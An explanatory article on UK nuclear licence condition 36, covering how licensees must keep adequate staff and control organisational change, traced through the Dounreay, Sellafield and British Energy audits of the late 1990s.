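# Organisational capability and control of organisational change at UK nuclear licensees

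## What a nuclear site licence asks of the organisation that holds it

A company that runs a nuclear site in the United Kingdom must keep enough competent people and enough money to run it safely. Before it reorganises a department, cuts jobs or hands work to contractors, it must assess how the change could affect safety and record its reasoning. Both duties come from licence condition 36 (LC 36), one of 36 standard conditions that the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), attaches to nuclear site licences. The condition dates from around 2000 and followed an audit of the generating company British Energy.

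The condition protects what the regulator calls organisational capability. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, defines this as a combination of the organisation's structure, its specialisms, the individual and collective competence of its people, and their capacity to do the work in hand. A company can be short of one of these while the rest seem adequate. For example, a fully staffed department may have lost the only person who understood how the reactor's coolant chemistry affects its pipework.

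### The licensee and the regulator

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to install or operate a reactor, fuel factory, enrichment or reprocessing plant, large store of radioactive matter or a few other kinds of installation on a site without a licence. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021) counted 36 licensed sites. The licence holders include EDF Energy, which has the operating power stations; Sellafield Ltd, which has the fuel and waste site in Cumbria; AWE, which makes nuclear weapons at Aldermaston and Burghfield; and GE Healthcare at Amersham.

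Only a body corporate can hold a licence. This company, the licensee, is legally responsible for safety on the site and cannot transfer the licence to another company. The licence has no expiry date and can run from construction to the final clean-up. ONR's current guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), requires a licensee that is a subsidiary to be the "controlling mind" on its site. The parent may supply funds and strategy, but the licensee must have authority over the site. If a company commits a health and safety offence through a director's consent, connivance or neglect, the authorities can prosecute that director, and a conviction can lead to disqualification.

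Until 2011 the regulator was the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then took over, and in 2014 it became Great Britain's statutory nuclear regulator in its own right under the Energy Act 2013. ONR decides who gets a licence and attaches whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety.

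An applicant has to satisfy ONR about its organisation early. LC 36 is one of eight "building block" conditions, along with those on training, competent persons and safety documentation, for which a company must have fully developed procedures when it applies. The company can submit the full safety report on its planned plant after ONR has granted the licence, but must do so before safety-related construction begins.

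### Safety cases and "adequate arrangements"

A safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a plant is safe. LC 14 requires the licensee to have arrangements for producing one for each phase of the plant's life, from design to decommissioning, and under LC 23 the licensee uses it to identify the limits within which the plant must run. British law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the safety case does not have to show that there is no risk. ONR explains that a licensee usually meets this standard by following established good practice. Where no established practice fits, the licensee must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

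Safety cases rely on people throughout. A claim that an operator will notice an alarm and close a valve within a few minutes holds only if a trained operator is at the panel. ONR's *LC 36*, an inspection guide issued in April 2026, therefore treats the safety case as where a licensee defines the qualifications and experience its safety roles require.

Few of the conditions say how to achieve any of this. Of the 36 printed in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), 21 contain the phrase "make and implement adequate arrangements" or a close variant. The licensee has to write its own procedures and follow them, so it breaches its licence if managers ignore a good procedure. ONR judges whether the procedures are adequate.

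The obvious reason for this design is that sites as different as a power station and a waste store can share one standard set of goals while each company fits its procedures to its own hazards. The demands can also be scaled to the hazard, as ONR's *Licensing and regulation of smaller licensee organisations with lower hazard installations* points out for companies with typically fewer than 50 people in posts that matter for nuclear safety. But an outsider can't tell from the conditions how many engineers a given site needs, because that answer is found in the licensee's own documents and the judgement of ONR's inspectors.

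Parts of this system are about to change. In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 recommendations of a review that had found that safety cases were too long and complex and that the sector was too cautious about risk. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a note by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, says a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation is likely to play some part in licensing, though how much of ONR's work it would take over is unclear. LC 36 has not yet changed; the April 2026 inspection guide gives the same text as the 2017 handbook.

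### The six paragraphs of LC 36

Paragraph 1 requires the licensee to have, and to keep, enough money and enough people to run the site safely. It does not use the word "arrangements", so the duty is to have the people and the money, whatever the licensee's procedures. Filling every post on the organisation chart is not enough to meet this duty, and ONR tells inspectors to confirm that the people in post can realistically do the work to the required standard and have the time for it.

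Money is harder to inspect, and ONR does not normally examine it on routine visits. Its inspectors look for symptoms, such as unfunded safety improvements, persistent shortages, delayed maintenance, or people who hold posts for long periods without the qualifications for them. They then have to find out whether money is the cause, since a national shortage of specialists would produce much the same symptoms. The duty stays with the licensee even when somebody else pays. The companies that clean up Britain's oldest nuclear sites get almost all their funds from a public body, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, but ONR still holds them to LC 36 and expects that they would very likely ask the Authority for more money if they ran short.

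Paragraph 2 requires adequate arrangements, which the industry calls management of change, to control any change to the licensee's organisational structure or resources that may affect safety. Because it includes resources, it covers staff cuts that leave the organisation chart unchanged. ONR interprets "safety" here as nuclear safety, and expects the arrangements to catch changes that look harmless individually, including "salami slicing", in which managers make a major change through a series of minor proposals. Paragraph 2 applies "without prejudice to the requirements of paragraph 1", so a licensee that follows its change procedure to the letter but ends up with too few people is still in breach of paragraph 1.

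Paragraphs 3 and 4 cover approval, and they recur almost word for word across the handbook. ONR may specify any part of the arrangements and require the licensee to submit it for approval. Once ONR has approved that part, the licensee may not alter it unless ONR approves the alteration, so ONR can freeze a procedure that it regards as important. Under these paragraphs, ONR approves the licensee's procedure for handling reorganisations, and an individual reorganisation can go ahead under that procedure without ONR's approval.

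Under paragraph 5, the procedure must classify changes by their safety significance. Licensees typically use four categories, of which Category 1 is the most serious. The procedure must also require documents that justify the safety of any proposed change and, where appropriate, provide for sending them to ONR.

Paragraph 6 gives ONR its strongest power under the condition. If ONR directs the licensee to halt a change to its structure or resources, the licensee must do so and may resume the change only with ONR's consent. Directions and consents must be in writing. The paragraph sets no test for using this power, so on its wording ONR need not show that the licensee has broken any other rule.

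ONR calls the powers written into the licence primary powers. It also uses derived powers, which come from the licensee's own arrangements. For example, a licensee's procedure may require ONR's agreement before the most serious changes are made. That requirement is binding because the licensee has a duty to implement its arrangements.

All six paragraphs of the condition apply to the whole company. ONR's inspection guide applies the condition to corporate headquarters and technical centres as well as the licensed site, and says that tenants on the site should also control their own changes. It also tells inspectors to check that licensees assess changes to the board and the executive team, where a change in composition or knowledge could significantly affect nuclear safety. A licensee's procedure should therefore cover the replacement of its chief executive as well as changes of shift manager.

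Four neighbouring conditions concern the same people:

- LC 10 (training) covers everyone on the site with responsibility for operations that may affect safety, so a reorganisation that hands people new duties also creates a training task.
- LC 11 (emergency arrangements) requires the licensee to be able to deal with an accident, which means that its staffing has to be enough for a bad night as well as an ordinary one.
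- LC 12 (competent persons) reserves duties that may affect safety for suitably qualified and experienced persons, known in the industry as SQEPs, so recruits add little to a licensee's capability for such duties until they have qualified.
- LC 26 (control and supervision) forbids any operation that may affect safety except under SQEPs appointed to control and supervise it, so a shortage of supervisors can bring work to a stop.

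### An organisation treated like plant

LC 36 is worded much like LC 22, the condition on physical modifications. LC 22 requires the licensee to control any modification to existing plant that may affect safety, classify modifications by their safety significance, document the justification and, where appropriate, send it to ONR. ONR may halt a modification, and the licensee may then resume only with ONR's consent. The matching sentences in LC 36 are nearly identical, but refer to "organisational structure or resources" instead of plant.

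Suppose a licensee wants to replace a cooling pump. Its engineers ask which safety functions depend on the pump and what could happen if the new one were badly designed or fitted. They use the answers to grade the job and write a justification, which somebody checks before work starts. If the licensee then wants to abolish a post in the team that looks after the safety case, it asks what the postholder does for safety, who would take on that work, whether they have the competence and the hours, and what could happen if nobody did it. It then grades and justifies the change in the same way as for the pump.

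A post is a position on the organisation chart, and a role is a specific responsibility. One post may carry several roles, so removing it can leave four or five without anyone responsible for them. To find those roles and measure the effect of a job cut, the licensee needs a nuclear baseline, which is its record and justification of the structure, posts, staff numbers and competences that nuclear safety requires.

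Under LC 22 the licensee must, where appropriate, divide a modification into stages, and ONR may specify that no stage begins without its consent. The handbook's conditions on construction, commissioning and decommissioning contain the same clause, but LC 36 does not. On the wording of LC 36 alone, ONR can stop a reorganisation once it is under way, but it can require its consent beforehand only if the licensee's own arrangements provide for that.

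The comparison is also imperfect because people, unlike equipment, adapt. When a post is removed, the remaining staff cover its work, stay late and find short cuts, so the organisation may still look sound months after it has lost something it needed. An assessment made on the day of the change can miss this entirely. ONR therefore asks inspectors to look for signs that weaknesses in the baseline, or operational pressures, are eroding safety over time.

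People also leave, without the proposal and justification that accompany a planned change. ONR treats the replacement of an individual mainly as a matter for LC 12, with the change procedure as a second check for wider effects. This works tolerably when several people have the same skills. A small company may have only one such person, whom the industry calls a singleton, and that person may hold two or more key roles. In its guidance for smaller licensees, ONR acknowledges that the company can refill the role but often cannot replace the experience at once.

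A new department also cannot be tested in the way that new plant can. LC 21 requires a full record of every commissioning test on new plant, and the licensee may not put the plant into normal operation until it has completed the appropriate stage. There are partial substitutes for such tests when the change is organisational. An applicant for a licence may go through a period of "shadow working", running its management arrangements as if the licence were already in force while ONR reviews how they perform. Emergency exercises under LC 11 test whether people can do their jobs together under some pressure. For an ordinary reorganisation, though, much of the evidence comes from a review after the change.

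That is late, which limits what ONR can achieve by halting a change. The licensee can often put the old part back if ONR stops a plant modification, but stopping a round of redundancies does not bring back the engineers who have already left. The justification written beforehand therefore matters more for an organisational change than for a change to a pump, even though the licensee has less certain evidence to put in it.

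## Job cuts and contractors at Dounreay and Sellafield, 1990 to 1999

Before LC 36, no licence condition required a company to justify a reorganisation in advance. In the 1990s the UK's nuclear companies cut staff, removed layers of management and gave work to contractors. Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland, and Sellafield both handled spent reactor fuel. The NII, the regulator at the time, set out the full effects of these changes at each site only after the staff had left.

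### The pressure to cut costs

In 1996 the government sold the more modern nuclear power stations to private investors as British Energy, a holding company that owned two licensees. The older Magnox stations stayed in public ownership and became part of British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran Sellafield. Dounreay belonged to another public body, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA).

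All of these companies were trying to spend less. The Health and Safety Executive's *United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998), written for an international review, acknowledged commercial pressure across the industry. According to the report, recent reorganisations had reduced licensees' own staff and increased their use of contractors. It gave no total for the jobs lost, but described a typical licensee with about 10,000 megawatts of modern plant as having some 6,500 employees, 40% of them in engineering.

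HSE called the shift to contractors "contractorisation" and recognised that it could cause a licensee to lose expertise. HSE was fairly relaxed about contractors who specialised in nuclear work and had a long-term relationship with the licensee. Even then, it wanted the licensee to keep enough skill to judge the contractor's work, a capability the industry later called being an "intelligent customer".

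BNFL was a state-owned company with increasingly commercial aims. In July 1999 ministers proposed selling 49% of it. They set it specific performance targets before the sale (Hansard, 1999). BNFL aimed to cut costs by 25% under one part of an internal programme called Beyond 2000.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that Laurence Williams, the chief inspector of nuclear installations, told a House of Commons committee in March 2000 that the previous few years had been a period of outsourcing, staff cuts and contractors. He said BNFL had been under pressure to "delayer", or remove levels of management. He saw no significant difference between public and private companies, although he said British Energy talked about what the City would say and questioned the inspectorate more.

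Dounreay and Sellafield support his view to the extent that both operators were publicly owned. They are weaker evidence that ownership makes no difference, because the government was preparing BNFL for investors and judging it partly by commercial standards.

### The Dounreay audit, 1998

UKAEA built Dounreay in the 1950s, and the site stopped producing power in 1994. UKAEA still had reactors to dismantle, a large stock of waste, and the fuel cycle area, a group of buildings where it reprocessed nuclear material. Over the next four years it moved much of the work and some management posts to contractors.

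In November 1996 an MP asked how many staff had left and what the contractors were doing. The minister treated these as operational matters for UKAEA (Hansard, 1996). By then HSE had served four improvement notices on the site in two years, each a legal order to correct a particular fault.

An NII inspector examined the fuel cycle area in 1997 and found that contracting out had already caused problems. Arthur (1998) reported in *Hazard alert at Dounreay in new safety scare* that UKAEA had privatised some of its skills in handling radioactive waste and then had to buy them back from the new company. Other contractors did not know the safety standards for nuclear work, and the inspector noticed an "us and them" attitude between contractors and management. UKAEA did not publish the inspector's report until June 1998.

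In May 1998 an excavation contractor's digger cut the main power cable at Dounreay, and the emergency back-up failed to take over. Managers waited an hour before declaring an emergency. The power was off for 12 hours according to Business Insurance, or 16 according to The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*. The government shut the plant down indefinitely, and on 15 May it announced an audit by the NII and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency. The first item in the audit's terms of reference, listed in Hansard (1998), was "the effects of contractorisation". The others included reprocessing, waste, decommissioning, the handling of incidents and the site's relationship with UKAEA's corporate management.

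UKAEA began to rebuild its own staff before the inspectors arrived. The site director, Roy Nelson, wrote to all 1,400 staff, saying that some of the criticism was deserved. According to *Dounreay officials order shake-up of key safety jobs* (Arthur, 1998), UKAEA would take 20 managers from contractors onto its own staff, hire 40 more people in engineering and add six radiation protection advisers. It also planned to bring senior posts back in-house when its contract with the consultants WS Atkins ended in 2001.

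The audit team started on 1 June and spent 19 days on the investigation. In September it published a report of about 150 pages with 143 recommendations. Its main finding was that over four years UKAEA had lost experienced staff, moved to contract labour and blurred the responsibilities for health and safety. The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* quoted the report's conclusion that these changes had "so weakened the management and technical base" that the site was badly placed to carry out its main task of decommissioning.

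The inspectors judged that UKAEA depended too heavily on contractors for key functions. In many cases it had delegated so much that it no longer controlled the work and could not understand how the contractors' activities affected safety. HSE did not object to the use of contractors as such, provided that UKAEA regained effective control of everything on the site. Staff also told the inspectors that senior managers rarely walked around the plant.

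Some of Dounreay's problems predated those four years, so the reorganisation can't have caused them. About 1,000 fuel elements, some of them jammed, were still inside a reactor that had shut down in 1977, and UKAEA had done virtually no work on it for a decade. The inspectors made the narrower, more defensible argument that the reorganisation had left UKAEA without the staff it needed to deal with old problems and unable to supervise the contractors who had replaced those staff.

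UKAEA had until 30 November to produce a costed plan, and the two regulators would then decide when the plant could restart and on what conditions. Donald Dewar, the Secretary of State for Scotland, kept the ban on new commercial reprocessing and ruled out reprocessing the material already there until UKAEA had dealt with every point in the report. UKAEA published its plan on the day it was due. Nuclear Engineering International reported that UKAEA accepted the need for a "culture change" but stressed that the audit had found the site under proper control and presently safe. Williams had also called the site "currently safe".

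Repairing the organisation was slow. By September 2000, two years after the audit report, UKAEA had closed nine of the 143 recommendations and completed another 20, which were in a six-month review, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NII expected a further 51, mainly on management and safety culture, to reach that stage soon. The Health and Safety Executive's *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site* records that all 143 were closed by April 2008. That date overstates the time needed to rebuild a management team, because 27 of the recommendations concerned long-term strategy for matters such as decommissioning and waste.

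### The Sellafield team inspection, 1999

Williams told MPs that BNFL's management had improved in the early 1990s, but that the company then divided itself and the Sellafield site into several businesses, which made management more complex. The NII wrote to BNFL at the time with its concerns about the reorganisation and the downsizing, but inspectors found much the same problems in September 1999.

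In the first half of that year the NII detected an apparent rise in incidents. Greenpeace's *Health and Safety Executive team inspection of the control and supervision* (2000) reproduces accounts of several from the inspectorate's quarterly reports. On 8 May workers broke an operating rule by opening shield doors to move fuel debris. On 27 May BNFL found that both pumps on a mechanism protecting against criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction, were out of service, and may have been for several days without staff noticing.

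Williams ordered a team inspection of the reprocessing and waste plants. It ran from 6 to 27 September and examined how BNFL controlled, managed and supervised its operations, whether it had enough staff and other resources, and what had caused the incidents. HSE published the results on 18 February 2000, with 28 recommendations.

The inspectors reached three conclusions, which IndustriALL's *Urgent Action Needed At British Nuclear Plant, Say Unions* quotes in full. Sellafield lacked a high-quality safety management system, and an overly complex management structure made this worse. It had too few resources to operate even the existing system. BNFL lacked an effective independent system of inspection and audit, and without one HSE did not see how the company could improve at an acceptable pace.

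Greenpeace's *Sellafield* (2000) gives more detail on staffing and sets quotations from the inspectors beside BNFL's claims about safety. Greenpeace wanted reprocessing to stop and presumably picked the most damaging passages, so the extracts are a poor guide to the balance of the full report. They are consistent with the three conclusions, which the unions accepted even though they wanted the site to have a future.

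The inspectors judged that staff cuts "had gone too far" in some areas, and some vacancies had long been unfilled. Most of the managers they interviewed had too much work to monitor safety adequately. Some spent up to half their time on company-wide programmes, including the one with the 25% savings target, and so spent too little time on the plant. The corporate safety director had too few staff and too little expertise available to him, and BNFL had removed him from its executive team.

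Some plant managers also did not know the basis for their own plants' specified staffing levels. The inspectors took this to mean that BNFL had failed to demonstrate that it could maintain safe operation and shutdown. This is arguably the most important staffing finding, because managers who don't know why a staffing level was set can't judge whether a lower one would be safe.

In the same month BNFL reported that workers had falsified measurements of fuel pellets made from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides (MOX). According to edie, Williams told MPs that staff cuts and outsourcing since the mid-1990s, together with the complicated management structure, had created the atmosphere in which this happened. The published investigation only partly supports his claim. The Health and Safety Executive's summary, *HSE Publishes Sellafield 'One Year On' Report* (2001), says the investigation found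 a systematic management failure, and lists tedious work, poor plant design and an easily manipulated data system as contributory factors. The list does not include a shortage of staff, so the link to job cuts rests largely on Williams's judgement as chief inspector.

HSE gave BNFL two months to produce a programme for meeting the 28 recommendations. Greenpeace described this as a threat to close operations unless safety improved within two months, but the minister's account in Hansard (2000) shows that the deadline was for producing the programme.

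BNFL responded in April 2000 by announcing 70 new staff, a team of independent compliance inspectors and a single director responsible for safety and operations across Sellafield, according to edie's *BNFL makes safety and management changes in bid to smooth privatisation plans*. It abandoned "matrix management", in which line managers and functional managers had shared authority. Three senior directors left, including the director of safety, and the company replaced all six non-executives. Norman Askew, the new chief executive, personally guaranteed that BNFL would meet every recommendation in full.

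The unions blamed the company for fragmented management and "irresponsible cuts to manning levels", though they supported its recovery plan. Seventy posts was a small number for a company of about 20,000 people. If it was enough, the shortages must have been mainly in particular skills and supervisory jobs, and the total headcount would not have shown them. A year later HSE confirmed that staffing at Sellafield had increased and found good progress on most of the recommendations, but it had formally closed only three of them. Nuclear Engineering International's *NII satisfied with Sellafield* later reported that BNFL had satisfied the inspectorate on the whole report.

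### What the NII could do about staffing before LC 36

In August 1998, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) said it had "sufficient powers under the licence" to regulate staff cuts. The statement was about civil power stations, but HSE attached the same 35 standard conditions to other nuclear sites. The audit team had already visited Dounreay by then, and it published its findings shortly afterwards.

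HSE examined a licensee's organisation most fully when it granted a licence. The applicant had to document its management structure and the safety responsibilities of key staff, and satisfy HSE that it had the resources to meet its obligations. HSE relicensed all the affected sites because of the 1996 restructuring, and each prospective licensee wrote a prospectus explaining how it would manage safety. The check was thorough, but it covered the company only as it was at the time of licensing, and managers could start removing posts afterwards.

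Once a site was running, the NII could act on the competence of particular workers. After about seven cubic metres of nitric acid escaped at a Sellafield plant in March 1999, the NII served an improvement notice requiring BNFL to ensure that the plant's workers were suitably qualified and experienced. Such a notice could correct a known weakness in one building, but it did not require BNFL to show that the whole site had enough people or to assess the next round of redundancies.

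HSE could also shut a plant until it was satisfied that the plant could run safely, but this was a drastic response to a redundancy plan whose effects might take years to appear. HSE acknowledged that much of the inspectorate's work was less formal and relied on persuading licensees, as the letter to BNFL did.

HSE expected licensees to justify staff cuts and show that safety would not suffer. It declined to set a minimum number of staff because it considered that the right number depended on the skills retained, the needs of the site and the licensee's control over bought-in expertise. Regulation therefore relied on the licensee's own justification, as it did elsewhere in the licensing system, but no licence condition required the licensee to write one for an organisational change.

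HSE was right about its powers in the sense that it could fill that gap by attaching a new licence condition. After a critical audit of Sellafield in 1986, it had attached a condition requiring BNFL to complete specified maintenance before restarting plants. HSE added the missing rule after its 1999 audit of British Energy, a private company that had also been cutting jobs. Williams told MPs that the new condition would help the NII control such changes.

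## The British Energy audit and the new licence condition, 1999 to 2000

Unlike Dounreay and Sellafield, British Energy had a written procedure for checking that its job cuts were safe, and the NII had inspected and broadly accepted it. When inspectors returned in 1999 to examine the effects of the cuts, they found that managers had let people go without meeting the procedure's conditions. By the time HSE published the results in January 2000, it had added a 36th condition to the standard set of licence conditions.

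### Job cuts under an accepted procedure

British Energy owned two licensees. Nuclear Electric ran six stations in England, including Sizewell B, the country's only pressurised water reactor (PWR), and Scottish Nuclear ran two in Scotland. In January 1999 they became British Energy Generation Limited and British Energy Generation (UK) Limited. Because these names are so similar, the companies are called the English and the Scottish licensee here.

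Both licensees had cut staff before privatisation in 1996. Shortly afterwards each began further cuts, under programmes called Vision 2000 in England and Route 21 in Scotland. A minister passed on the company's assurance that the cuts would "in no way compromise" its commitment to safety, and added that the NII would need to be satisfied (Hansard, 1996). By January 2000 British Energy had shed just over 1,000 jobs since privatisation, according to a ministerial answer (Hansard, 2000).

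The NII judged the staffing acceptable when it relicensed the stations in 1996, but it had some doubts and planned to check the numbers in certain specialisms and the use of contractors again later. In 1997 and early 1998 it inspected how the licensees were managing their cuts. Before someone left on voluntary severance, managers had to establish that the organisation could cope without them, usually because the work had gone or nobody needed the role any more. These preconditions were known as "enablers". The licensees amended the process in response to the inspection findings, and the NII concluded that it should leave enough staff if managers applied it rigorously. The NII still had concerns about some safety departments that were already short of people.

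A follow-up inspection was due in late 1998, but British Energy first asked to merge the two companies into a single licensee. It proposed to combine their technical teams and management on 1 January 1999 and apply for the new licence later. Late in the discussions it disclosed that commercial obstacles could delay the single licence for years, but said it still wanted to combine the teams on the same date. The NII agreed to a joint board and to the merger of functions that did not matter for safety. It withheld agreement to the rest until it had audited both licensees.

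By then the NII had other reasons to worry. The licensees had submitted poor periodic safety reviews, the reassessments of each station done every ten years, and had fallen behind with the plant modifications promised in them. They would not make long-term commitments to research, and some of their technical advice was weak. The NII had pursued each problem separately, but there were enough of them to suggest a common cause.

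### How the inspectors judged the two companies

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American campaign group, sent the inspectors' final report to the US nuclear regulator because British Energy half-owned a company that was buying American reactors. According to the report, the main team of eleven nuclear inspectors started at the English licensee's technical centre near Gloucester in March 1999, moved to the Scottish licensee's centre at East Kilbride in April, and visited key contractors in May. The team interviewed more than 250 people in confidence, including everyone at some levels of the two companies, and checked what they said against company documents.

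The NII judged the companies more harshly in this audit than in its inspections of 1997 and 1998, when it had found them acceptable. The earlier inspections had concentrated on the procedure for cutting jobs, while the audit concentrated on the organisation that remained.

The inspectors' standard came from the Nuclear Installations Act, under which the licensee must be the "user" of the site. The NII took "user" to mean the company that controls the site from day to day and manages the plant with its own staff. The company may use contractors if it remains an intelligent customer.

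For the audit, the NII wrote that a licensee needs its own core team that can set and interpret safety standards, understand the safety case throughout the life of the plant, preserve the company's knowledge and maintain a supply of qualified people. The simplest test was to ask whether the team could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared, and when it had last done so. The NII believed that people lose key detail without hands-on practice, so an engineer who had spent five years managing contracts might fail.

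### Too few people, and no agreed minimum

Much of the trouble arose because both licensees had assumed that after privatisation they could do less work, for example on plant modifications, and would therefore need fewer people. The English licensee called this "doing less, with less". Its workload did not fall as expected, but the staff left anyway. Managers filled the gaps with contractors, some of them former employees who had just taken voluntary severance. The remaining staff then had to supervise the contractors as well as deal with the safety issues.

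The Scottish licensee kept people in post until the planned work had gone, as its procedure required. But it substantially underestimated the unplanned work involved in running stations, so some of its staff were overloaded too.

Neither company had worked out how far the cuts could safely go, which the inspectors called the overriding issue. They had expected the English licensee to have clearly defined the skills it must keep, but it had not. It depended on a single expert in each of several specifically nuclear subjects. Some of these experts had already left for other jobs, and the company had struggled to replace them.

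The Scottish licensee had at least started a register of the posts that needed SQEPs and the people qualified to fill them. The inspectors liked the idea, but the entries were worrying. In some technical areas every qualified person was a contractor, in others there was only one employee, and at least one area had nobody. The company aimed to have two qualified people for each post, including at least one employee, which the inspectors regarded as a bare minimum. Departments also had no consistent criteria for adding people to the register or removing those who no longer practised the skill.

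Neither licensee had a policy on when and why to use contractors. The English licensee was developing long-term partnerships with outside firms. The Scottish licensee relied on "satellite offices", in which named contractor staff worked to its requirements and appeared on its register. The inspectors accepted that these arrangements could bring in good people, but thought the licensees might lose control of the work and the knowledge that came with it. At the English licensee, they found only one manager with anything formally written down about the intelligent customer role.

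Staff in both companies were working significant overtime, some of it unpaid, and were not recording all of it. This undermined the case for the cuts, because managers could not tell how much effort the existing work took. Overall, the inspectors judged that staffing in some key safety areas was at the level needed to do the work and meet a licensee's duties, and that in a limited number of areas it was below that level.

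### How the safeguards gave way

The preconditions in the change procedure were supposed to prevent this. The inspectors checked a small sample of records and found that managers had turned firm conditions into open-ended promises. For example, a requirement to provide a trained replacement before someone left had become a requirement to "provide training". Measures meant for exceptional cases, such as putting off work or hiring contractors, had become normal. Managers had sometimes signed the justification after the person had left.

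The inspectors also questioned the design of the procedure. It allowed staff departures to proceed after assessment even when they left only one person with a scarce skill, which is hard to avoid if nobody has set a minimum for that skill. The sample was too small to show how often managers broke the rules, but the records do show that the NII's approval of a procedure in 1998 was poor evidence of how managers applied it.

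The planned merger would have put more strain on the same people. Few staff below senior level knew what extra duties they would have, and most work programmes allowed no time for those duties or for travel between Gloucester and East Kilbride. The merger also raised a licensing problem that the NII had not previously considered in detail. Each licensee was supposed to control its own operations and judge the advice it received, but in a combined team, an engineer employed by the English licensee might advise a Scottish station. The inspectors thought the simplest remedy was to form a single licensee.

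The inspectors also credited both companies with keeping a safety division independent of the engineers who wrote the safety cases, and found the experienced staff to be of a uniformly high standard. Senior managers had relaxed some reduction targets when departments argued against them, and some groups said the cuts had made them more efficient. The inspectors concluded that the problems were significant over the medium to long term but did not threaten the immediate safety of the stations.

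### The leaked draft

In late summer 1999, before the final report was published, somebody leaked a draft to the Sunday Times, which raised the concern that Sizewell B would have nobody qualified to deal with a severe accident. British Energy called this "nonsense", according to Nuclear Engineering International. Its spokesman said that the licence already required the company to have the resources for an emergency, and that the draft was about technical support staff, not staffing at particular plants. Mike Low, managing director of British Energy Generation, complained that the draft ignored measures already in place and predicted a "far more balanced" final report.

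The NII replied that the draft was a working document for discussion with the company and that the stations were operating within acceptable safety cases. It said it was looking for signs of future decline because it could not risk waiting until it was too late.

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service's *British Energy, Amergen and U.S. Nuclear Safety* quotes the draft at length and is the main source for its wording. The group was campaigning against British Energy's American purchases, so it had strong reason to pick the worst passages. According to the extracts, the company had only one expert in each of several subjects, including graphite, fire, radiation chemistry and criticality, and none in severe accidents.

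British Energy was right that the draft concerned specialist support. Operators at Sizewell B could be trained for an emergency even if the company had no specialist at its technical centre to advise them. But the lack of a specialist was still a gap, and the company's reply about its licence obligations did not address it.

The final report is milder in several places:

- **Workload.** In an extract published by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, the inspectors wrote in the draft that British Energy had expected to reduce "safety related work", and had cut staff "without any reduction in workload". In the final report they wrote only of "work", and said that the English licensee had not achieved "the expected reduction".
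- **Priorities.** The draft extracts describe a widespread attitude that threats to electricity output came first and that less immediate safety work could wait. In the final report the inspectors cited cases in which the company had delayed profitable work to finish safety projects, and said they had found no sign that anyone was suppressing safety issues.
- **Overtime.** The draft referred to a long-hours culture and to staff cuts that had gone "too far in a variety of areas". The final report is more restrained about long hours, but it still concludes that cuts had gone too far in some areas of the English licensee.
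- **Severe accidents.** The draft's stark list of single experts is gone from the final report, in which the inspectors asked the English licensee to "strengthen" its expertise in criticality, graphite and severe accidents. They also told it to define the minimum PWR expertise it needed and never fall below it.

Low was partly right about the measures already in place. In the final report, the inspectors credited the English licensee with enlarging its graphite team and spreading the knowledge of its one remaining expert. But they also told it to "recover" its expertise in radiation chemistry, which suggests that this capability had not improved since the draft.

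The draft also mentioned plans for about 300 more job cuts, whose technical basis was "not clear" to the inspectors. The NII left the number out of the final report but demanded a halt to the cuts, so its main conclusion did not change. The campaign group itself told the US regulator that the final version confirmed the draft's conclusions but left out much of the detailed reasoning.

### The 103 recommendations and the hold on job cuts

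HSE published the report on 27 January 2000, as a ministerial answer in Hansard (2000) confirms. The licensees had four weeks to produce action plans for its 103 recommendations, of which 99 fall under four headings:

| Subject | English licensee | Scottish licensee | Typical demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate management | 4 | 2 | Ensure that people who set group strategy understand nuclear requirements |
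| Management of safety | 11 | 10 | Define the skills the company must keep, and stop planned job cuts |
| Use of contractors | 9 | 3 | Write a policy, and plan for the loss of a key contractor |
| Particular departments | 41 | 19 | Add staff or expertise in a named group |

Two more recommendations dealt with the merger, and two required the action plans themselves.

The departmental recommendations show most clearly where the inspectors thought the damage was. They wanted more staff in the English group that assessed the strength of reactor structures and more people for periodic safety reviews. They told the company to review its decision to abolish the post of company fire safety officer. They also wanted enough staff for the independent checking of safety cases, which is easy to cut because the plant can run well without it for a while.

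One recommendation closely anticipated the new licence condition. The English licensee planned to move industrial safety inspection into its occupational health group, and the inspectors told it to make "a robust safety case" first, which meant justifying an organisational change in the same way as a change to a reactor.

Both licensees had to stop planned reductions until they could show that their workload forecasts were reliable and that their change procedures would not harm safety. In a later progress report, summarised by Nuclear Engineering International, HSE proposed to narrow this hold because the licensees could not prove that a new procedure worked if they were not allowed to change anything. HSE discussed sorting proposals into those unrelated to safety, those that affected safety without reducing staff, and those that reduced staff in safety-related areas. The hold would apply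 only to the last group. Before any proposal in that group could proceed, the licensees had to collect them all and show the NII the structure and resources they would end up with. This was a sensible way to prevent large cuts from being made in small steps.

By the time of that progress report, the NII had closed six of the 103 recommendations. Seven more were awaiting its assessment, the licensees were working on 46, and 14 were at the proposal stage. The NII had not yet seen a proposal for the remaining 30. To close a recommendation, a licensee had to submit evidence that it had made the improvement and explain how it would check that the improvement worked, so the number closed understated what the companies had done. Laurence Williams, the chief inspector, said progress had been slower than he would have liked but "not unreasonable", and did not expect to close all the recommendations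 much before the end of 2002.

The licensees had made some substantial changes. Both now used the same process to define technical roles and list the people qualified for them, and senior managers had to approve any arrangement with limited cover. A new procedure for contractors required managers to consider reasons for keeping work in-house, and to confirm before signing a contract that the licensee had enough people to manage it. The licensees also said they had finally achieved the workload reductions on which they had based the original job cuts. The NII wanted to see the new planning system cope with unplanned work before accepting this.

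### "Control of organisational change"

HSE introduced LC 36 between the audit visits in the spring of 1999 and the publication of the audit report on 27 January 2000. The report refers to 35 standard conditions attached to each licence, and a footnote adds that HSE had brought in another since the audit.

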